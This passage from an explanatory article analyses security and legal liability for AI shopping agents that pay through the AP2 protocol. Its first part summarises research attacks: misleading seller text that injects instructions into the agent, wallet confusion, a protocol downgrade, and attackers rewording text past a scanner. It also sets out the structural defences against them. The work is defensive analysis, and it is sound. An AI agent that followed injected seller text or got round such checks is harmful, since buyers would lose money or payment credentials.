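Here C is the threat's severity on a standard scale for software flaws, and A measures how much the threat involves ten features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use. Misleading text that reaches the agent before signing has C = 8.3 and A = 6.5, for a score of 7.2, which is just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating. Replaying a mandate has a higher C, 8.9, but scores at most 6.7 because it depends less on agent behaviour. Even a flaw with the maximum C of 10 needs an A of at least 4.5 to be rated high, so a medium threat could cost a buyer more than a high one.

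Eight threats rate as high in at least one design. The researchers demonstrated all eight in five attacks on a system they built themselves.

| High-rated weaknesses | What the attack achieves |
|---|---|
| A loosened instruction to a sub-agent, misleading seller text and a careless conversion of a seller's quote | The buyer signs a mandate for up to $80 to buy a $50 camera |
| Tools with confusingly similar names, and a wallet that doesn't check who is calling it | A competitor uses wallet functions in another store's transaction |
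| One wallet service that mixes data from different stores | A seller obtains a payment token belonging to a rival's customer |
| A silent switch to an older version of AP2 | The purchase loses version 0.2's defences against replay |
| Risk information that nobody verifies | A thief with a stolen card avoids the bank's extra identity check |

Only the camera attack centres on a buyer who signs for terms they didn't want. The other four mostly help an outsider obtain payment credentials or bypass a security check, and more careful constraints wouldn't prevent them. All five demonstrations show that an attack works when a system has particular weaknesses, but they don't show how common those weaknesses are.

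The ratings are fairly repeatable. One researcher scored the catalogue, then eight outside raters scored samples from it, and their severity bands matched the researcher's in 111 of 120 ratings. A different threat-finding method matched 32 of the catalogue's 48 entries and found no threats outside it, although it worked from the same description of AP2.

Automatic scanning was less dependable. The researchers' scanner found all six threats it looked for in the shared-server design, but only three of five in the design with teams of sub-agents, where it missed the misleading seller text. Developers therefore still need to test the whole system with hostile listings.

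### Checking the basket against the listing

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* also proposes a defence, called A-VIP. It mostly ignores the wording of listings and checks what the agent does with them:

1. When the agent needs a payment method, it sends the wallet a session number. The wallet works out which customer is logged in, and issues a single-use token tied to the seller and the basket. The agent has no way to name another customer.
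2. When the agent displays products, it saves a snapshot of each product's identifier, price and currency.
3. Before payment, ordinary code compares the signed basket with the snapshot. Each item must have been on display at the same price, the quantity must not exceed the buyer's request, and the total must equal the sum of the lines. The payment must go to the seller that displayed the product.
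4. If the buyer hasn't set a budget, the code also finds the cheapest product that met the request. If the basket costs more, the buyer has to confirm it.

The first step blocks the wallet-lookup attack. A simple access check in the wallet could do the same, but tying the token to a basket also prevents another seller from reusing it. In the tests, the snapshot comparison caught all seven kinds of altered basket and blocked no legitimate ones. It allows tax, delivery and discounts as separate lines if the seller displayed them or the buyer authorised them.

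The snapshot comparison accepted all 68 baskets produced by successful false claims, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. The confirmation rule then referred all 68 to the buyer. The rule can't verify the seller's claim, so the buyer has to decide, possibly without knowing whether the claim is true.

This rule also interrupts legitimate purchases. In a test of 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, it triggered a confirmation prompt for all 16 requests without a budget and none of the eight with one.

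A stated budget reduces protection against a more expensive product that still fits the budget, although the paper concludes that it removes the unnecessary prompts with no loss of protection. Suppose the buyer of the $80 shoes states a budget of $150. The rule treats the $150 pair as already approved, so the false claim costs the buyer $70 without warning. A buyer who stated no budget would have been asked. Elsewhere the paper says the rule catches such purchases under a generous budget, but the version it defines and tests asks for no confirmation once the buyer has stated a budget.

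A better rule would treat the budget as an upper limit and still have the agent ask the buyer when the basket costs much more than the cheapest match, for example 25% more. This would bring back some of the prompts. Buyers should probably choose the percentage themselves. *Preference Is Not Permission* collected 1,110 judgments from fifteen people on when their own agent could act, and kept the full spread of answers because people disagree about this.

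The defence has other gaps:

- A confirmation prompt helps only if the buyer reads it.
- The code has to decide which products count as a match. If it drops the $80 pair because the listing calls it discontinued, the $150 pair becomes the cheapest match and there is no prompt.
- A worse product at the same price passes. For concert tickets, that could mean seats at the back for the price of seats near the stage.

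The snapshot is also only as reliable as whoever records it. A-VIP assumes an honest shopping agent, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that when an agent decides, its record is the only record of the terms displayed. Conventional code could save the listing as it arrives from the seller, before the language model reads it. Sellers could also sign their listings, which would give the buyer evidence if a claim proved false.

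A-VIP includes a scanner that looks for suspicious wording, but only as a backup. Attackers who could see its verdicts and reword their text got past it with 79% of the basket instructions and 17% of the wallet instructions. The structural checks don't examine wording, so attackers can't evade them by rewording. They also don't need a language model. The researchers estimate that the whole defence takes about 20 milliseconds of computing time for a typical purchase.

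### Whether constraints limit the loss

AP2's security documentation lists the threat that prompt injection could lead an agent to a malicious product or a poor decision. It says that constraints keep the worst-case impact "strictly bounded".

If the wanted item costs p and the mandate's ceiling is C, the most the buyer can overpay in a single payment is C − p. With an $80 item and a $150 ceiling, that is $70, or 87.5% of the item's price. A lower ceiling reduces the possible loss but makes an honest purchase more likely to fail, for instance if delivery brings the total to $92 and the ceiling is below that.

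| Ceiling | Most the buyer can overpay for the $80 item | Does an honest total of $92 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| $85 | $5 | No |
| $100 | $20 | Yes |
| $150 | $70 | Yes |
| None | No limit | Yes |

The $70 figure is also correct only if the buyer gets something at least as useful as the $80 item. If the shoes don't fit and the seller refuses a refund, the buyer loses the full $150.

Constraints on the goods should help more, since a mandate that lists only the $80 pair rules out the $150 pair whatever the price ceiling. But the seller checks the purchase against those constraints, and a seller that makes a false claim may also skip the check. If the false claim reaches the agent before the principal signs, the agent might draft a mandate that lists only the $150 pair, and the seller's check would then enforce the mistake.

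A-VIP tested part of AP2's argument. It ran the results of false claims across 27 models through AP2's own code for two constraints, the list of permitted payees and the amount range.

| Effect of the false claim | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to another firm | 634 | The payee list rejects all of them |
| Price rises above the displayed price | 534 | A ceiling at the displayed price rejects all of them |
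| Basket gains an extra item at the same total | 597 | The ceiling accepts all of them |
| Agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling rejects all of them, but a generous one doesn't |

This supports AP2 on redirected payments. It also shows that blocking an overcharge depends on the exact price ceiling. In the price cases, the seller charged $401.35 for a product displayed at $349. A $400 ceiling would have stopped that charge, but a $450 ceiling would not.

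The main experiments used AP2's sample agent for attended purchases, which sets no constraints, so this safeguard had nothing to enforce. The 90%, 56% and 73.3% success rates therefore don't show that constraints fail. The sample agent for unattended purchases does set constraints, but the researchers left a live test of false claims against it to future work.

Constraints can't limit the wallet-lookup attack, because the agent asks for payment methods before there is a basket or a mandate to check. A stranger's card details can therefore leak even if every later check works.

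Faulty code can also weaken the bound. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in AP2 v0.2. One is a timing flaw in the sample code for redeeming payment tokens. Such flaws can let two requests use the same token before the system marks it as spent, which could double the loss. The paper also says AP2 leaves payee constraints unenforced. AP2's specification does tell verifiers to check any payee list in a mandate, but doesn't require the mandate to have one.

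Wallets could suggest a ceiling close to the price the buyer expects to pay. For the $80 shoes, a wallet might suggest $95 and ask the buyer to approve any higher total. That would cut the largest possible overpayment from $70 to $15, although the buyer might miss a sale while the agent waited for an answer.

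## Deciding who bears the loss from a wrong purchase

When the wrong goods arrive, the buyer, the seller, the firm behind the shopping agent and the bank may each argue that someone else should pay. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, describes a possible dispute in which the seller filled an order it thought it could trust, the platform says its agent stayed within its settings, and the buyer never meant to allow the purchase. Signed mandates can settle some of the facts, but who pays depends on the law and the card networks' rules.

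### Putting the records together

Suppose the buyer of a $199 pair of shoes complains to the bank. The Payment Mandate doesn't describe the shoes, so the bank also needs the Checkout Mandate. Under AP2, the seller or the shopping agent may be able to supply that mandate and its receipt. The agent, the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor may be able to supply the Payment Mandate and its receipt. An investigator then does the following:

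1. Check the Checkout Mandate as the seller should have done, including its signatures and constraints.
2. Compute the hash of the signed checkout again.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt contains the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Check the Payment Mandate, using the checkout hash to confirm that the payment was for this order.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt contains the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

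If every step succeeds, the records count under AP2 as evidence of what the user and each firm saw. For an unattended purchase, the user saw only the open mandates. The records also don't show what arrived. If the checkout lists a red item and the warehouse sends a blue one, the signed records still match each other, and the dispute depends on photographs and delivery records, as it would without an AI agent.

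The investigator has to compare the mandate's expiry time with the time of purchase, although AP2's dispute steps don't mention this. The sample shoe mandates last one hour, so they will have expired before anyone complains.

The seller's copy of the mandate can also mislead, because the agent may have hidden part of it. If the mandate allowed red or blue, an agent buying the blue pair would reveal only the blue entry, and the seller's copy would look as if the buyer had asked only for blue. An investigator should get the full version from the agent or, better, from the buyer's wallet if it kept one.

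AP2 leaves out of scope how records are stored and retrieved, but suggests that a later version could let investigators request the Checkout Mandate automatically, using the checkout hash in the Payment Mandate. TinyFish, a company newsletter, reports that Visa's rules require firms to keep order confirmations for 120 days. EU law gives payers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so some records could disappear before the payer complains.

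### The scenarios in the 2025 specification

AP2's 2025 specification lists six kinds of dispute and the main evidence for each. The table below uses the 2026 names for the mandates.

| What went wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The buyer made the purchase but calls it fraud to get a refund | The mandate the buyer signed |
| The agent picked the wrong item and the buyer approved it | The closed Checkout Mandate, which shows the wrong item and the buyer's signature |
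| The agent, acting alone, broke a signed condition | The open mandate compared with the final order |
| The seller took the money and didn't deliver | A valid mandate and payment confirmation, with no proof of delivery |
| A thief took over the buyer's account and used the agent | Authentication data from the session and the signing |
| An attacker changed the order on its way between firms | Signature checks, which should expose the change |

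The specification presents its table as an outline of how liability could be allocated, but the table lists only the evidence, not who pays. The specification also calls the table a guide, not a binding contract, because each payment network will set its own liability terms.

AP2's general principle in 2025 was that responsibility should usually fall on the user, the seller or the card issuer, and on the AI agent only when a decision that the purchase depended on was wrong. An AI agent has no money, so the firm that provides it, which isn't one of those three parties, would presumably bear the loss.

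### Blue shoes instead of red

Suppose a buyer asks for a red pair of shoes for under $200, and the agent buys a blue pair for $199.

If the buyer was present and approved the blue pair, the closed Checkout Mandate lists that pair and has the buyer's signature. The seller then has a strong case, even if the buyer barely glanced at the screen. But if the seller's signed checkout described the blue pair as red, the record supports the buyer. And if the agent's provider signed on the buyer's behalf, the signature is weaker evidence that the buyer agreed.

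If the buyer was away and the open mandate listed only the red pair, the record shows that the agent broke a signed condition and that the seller received this mandate but accepted the order even though its line-items check should have failed. The buyer has a good argument against both firms, but the record doesn't establish how to divide the loss between them. If the agent had instead exceeded the $200 ceiling, the credential provider would have been the firm that missed it, since the seller normally doesn't see the ceiling.

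The hardest case, for which the 2025 table has no row, is an open mandate that doesn't restrict the colour. A buyer might ask for red, but the agent might list both the red and blue styles, as in AP2's line-items example, perhaps because it took the colour as a preference. The blue pair then passes every check, and the seller can produce a complete set of valid records.

The buyer's best evidence is the original request, which is probably in the agent provider's logs. An article in Fortune (2026) proposes that the provider preserve the request and convert it into limits that the user approves. If the user is looking for a shirt, the limits might let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or authorize another agent to buy. Investigators can then compare the limits with the original words to see whether the conversion was wrong.

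In the shoe example, that comparison would show that the agent dropped "red" while drafting the mandate. But the provider has a reason to lose or edit the request, so the signed mandate should contain a hash of the original request. AP2 has no field for this.

### Whether the purchase binds the buyer

Under US agency law, an agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, while apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Suppose an employer tells an employee to buy red shoes but tells the shop that the employee may choose any pair. If the employee buys blue ones, the shop can hold the employer to the sale because the employee had apparent authority.

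A mandate works much like the message to the shop. If it lists only the red pair, the seller can't reasonably believe that the agent may buy the blue pair. If it lists both, the seller can rely on the mandate, whatever the buyer told the agent in private. The buyer could still have a claim against the agent's provider if the agent ignored a private instruction.

Courts may not apply agency law directly to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. On that view, the purchase is the buyer's own act, and the buyer can't avoid responsibility for it by arguing that the tool exceeded its authority.

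The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as an automated program that can act without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew the terms. In their 1999 commentary, the drafters described these programs as tools, but they anticipated that AI might one day make them autonomous and left courts room to respond.

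UETA has two rules on errors that could matter here:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and one of them skipped it, the other can undo an error that the procedure would have caught. A seller that skipped the line-items check on a red-only mandate might lose the sale this way.
- A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo it if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person has to report the error promptly, return the goods or follow the seller's instructions for them, and not have benefited from them.

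Neither rule helps much when the mandate never restricted the colour. The seller did not skip any step, and the error came from the buyer's shopping agent. A court might treat that agent as the provider's program, but the buyer could have corrected the draft mandate on the trusted surface before signing.

That leaves the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes lets a party out of a contract if the other side had reason to know of the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. It raises the questions of whether the customer should bear that risk, whether a disclaimer from the agent's provider is enough to impose it, and when the mistake should be obvious to the other side. An order for one pair of blue shoes looks normal to the seller, so this argument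 probably fails too.

### When the bank has to give a refund

US law caps what consumers lose to unauthorised payments if they notify the bank in time. The typical caps are $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). But the caps may cover only purchases by agents the consumer didn't authorise, which would exclude an authorised agent's mistakes.

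Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone without actual authority started it and the consumer got no benefit. But if a consumer gives someone access to the account and that person exceeds their authority, the official commentary makes the consumer fully liable until they tell the bank to stop that person's transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. A buyer with signed proof that the agent broke a condition of the mandate could therefore still get nothing from the bank.

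Under AP2, the buyer might counter that they never handed over access to the account, because the agent never holds the card details, only a token for a single purchase. This argument seems reasonable but untested. FBT Gibbons says no regulator has addressed a gap in Regulation E for purchases that follow an agent's rules but fall outside the consumer's real expectations.

Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out that the regulation also requires banks to investigate an "incorrect" transfer. The shoe purchase probably doesn't qualify, because the right amount went to the right seller.

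Regulation Z treats a credit card payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin says arguably covers an agent that exceeds its limits. But the regulation also lets buyers dispute goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. A buyer whose mandate allowed only red shoes can argue that blue ones weren't what they agreed to. That argument is harder to make if the mandate allowed both colours, because the signed checkout listed blue shoes and blue shoes arrived. Goodwin expects some buyers to present regret as a delivery problem, and notes that when such disputes succeed, the seller usually bears the loss.

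Companies have less protection. For business payment orders and wire transfers, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. But if the buyer and bank have agreed that an open mandate counts as consent, a purchase that satisfies the mandate is probably authorised, even if it isn't what the buyer wanted.

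Another EU rule suits open mandates well. If a payer authorises a payment made through a seller without knowing the exact amount, and the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected, they can ask the bank for a refund within eight weeks. The buyer who approved up to $80 for a $50 camera might benefit from this rule, but it does not cover receiving a camera in the wrong colour.

An EU consumer whose agent buys the wrong shoes may not need payment law. Consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, paying at most the return postage. This right doesn't cover tickets for a leisure event on a set date, so buying the wrong concert seats would be a much bigger problem.

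The payment method can remove most of these options. FBT Gibbons notes that x402, which settles purchases in stablecoins, has no built-in right to reverse a payment. AP2's code samples include x402 payments, so if two buyers had identical mandates but one paid by card and the other through x402, only the card buyer could ask for a chargeback.

### Authenticating a payment before its details are known

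EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

The authentication must also produce a code tied to a specific amount and payee, and the payer must be aware of both. If either one changes, the code stops working. This requirement, called dynamic linking, prevents an attacker from using a buyer's approval of €199 for a shoe shop to send €1,990 somewhere else.

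AP2 fits this rule well when the buyer is present, because the closed Payment Mandate contains the exact amount and payee. For an unattended purchase, the buyer signs an open mandate that might allow up to €200 at any of three shops. The agent later signs a closed mandate for €185 at one of them. No single document then contains both the buyer's approval and the exact amount and payee.

There are several partial solutions:

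- **Block the maximum amount.** For a card payment whose final amount is unknown, the code can refer to the amount the payer agrees to have blocked. The buyer still has to choose the shop in advance, and blocking €1,000 for tickets that go on sale in six weeks would be inconvenient.
- **Let the seller start the payment.** A buyer can authenticate once when setting up an agreement with a shop, which then charges the card later. FBT Gibbons explains that the card networks link these charges to an earlier transaction with the cardholder, which may not exist if the agent picks a new shop.
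- **Use an exemption.** EU rules exempt some payments of up to €30, repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and some payments of up to €500 that a payment firm with low fraud rates considers low risk. The shoes might qualify, but tickets at €990 wouldn't.

A payment that could qualify as low risk may still look suspicious when an agent makes it. Card issuers assess risk from signals such as typing patterns and location, according to FBT Gibbons. An agent running in a data centre doesn't type, so the issuer is likely to ask for a one-time code or fingerprint that the agent can't provide.

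Issuers have a reason to require strong authentication. If a payer's bank doesn't require it, the payer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

Visa reports that every purchase in its European trial programme for agents used payment passkeys, which it says support compliance with the EU rules. TinyFish counts over 30 card issuers and four merchants in the live transactions Visa announced in July. A passkey works well if the buyer approves the final price at checkout. An approval given weeks earlier that sets only a maximum price seems less likely to satisfy those rules.

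### What card networks and regulators have said

Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for agent purchases. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework on 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, firms that provide payment agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Following these rules probably protects a firm from network fines but not from a customer's claim that the firm's agent exceeded its authority.

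TinyFish quotes a Visa rule that makes the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says Visa has confirmed that its zero-liability guarantee covers purchases by agents. Both could be true if the guarantee covers charges the cardholder never authorised and the other rule covers what their own agent does. The cardholder would then bear the loss for the blue shoes. But both accounts are secondhand, and a purchase that breaks a signed condition could plausibly fall under either rule.

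Visa says it can check purchases against the buyer's limits. Its *Security and Trust* gives the example "Buy these shoes, but don't spend over 100 USD." Visa would need details of the order to check the shoes as well as the price. Visa's consulting arm says the industry still needs new models for structured basket data, signed intent and liability.

Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention AI agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them, although the company has separate programmes for agent payments. TinyFish found no agent-specific dispute code or field for a mandate's contents in either network's public guides. A seller with strong evidence may therefore have no standard way to submit it.

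American Express has made the most generous promise to buyers. The Paypers reports that it has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. But Suresh's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes who bears the loss as largely undecided across the industry.

US officials have mostly identified the problem without solving it. In August 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began reconsidering who can access financial data as a consumer's representative, and whether that person or firm must act in the consumer's interest. FBT Gibbons notes that this won't close the gap in Regulation E. In September 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the open problems for shopping agents, according to Chargeflow. Chargeflow also reports that the Federal Trade Commission has signalled that existing law already applies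 to these agents.

### Whether the record protects the buyer

Signed records are useful because they stop anyone from inventing authority the buyer never gave. Without a signed record, the agent's provider could claim that the buyer had agreed to spend $250, and the buyer would have only their word against the firm's logs. A record the buyer had signed with a $200 limit would disprove that claim. Sellers benefit too, because a customer who approved a purchase can't easily call it fraud later.

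A detailed record can make a missing condition look like a deliberate choice. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The booking meets every preference the traveller selected. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, but a mandate would contain only the conditions the booking met. The traveller may then bear the loss, even though the agent wrote the mandate and left the condition out.

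Both arguments seem right. A mandate should be strong evidence about the conditions it contains but weak evidence about anything it leaves out. Contract law often interprets unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them, and a similar approach would work here. The seller of the blue shoes could not have known about the buyer's request, so it should usually keep the sale. The agent's provider received the word "red" and failed to encode it, so it should compensate the buyer.

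Providers could try to avoid this through their terms of service, and few people would sue over a $199 pair of shoes. A guarantee like the one from American Express is more practical because the buyer doesn't have to go to court. Whoever funds it will still need the original request to check whether the buyer asked for red shoes, or asked only for "running shoes" and then disliked the blue pair that arrived.
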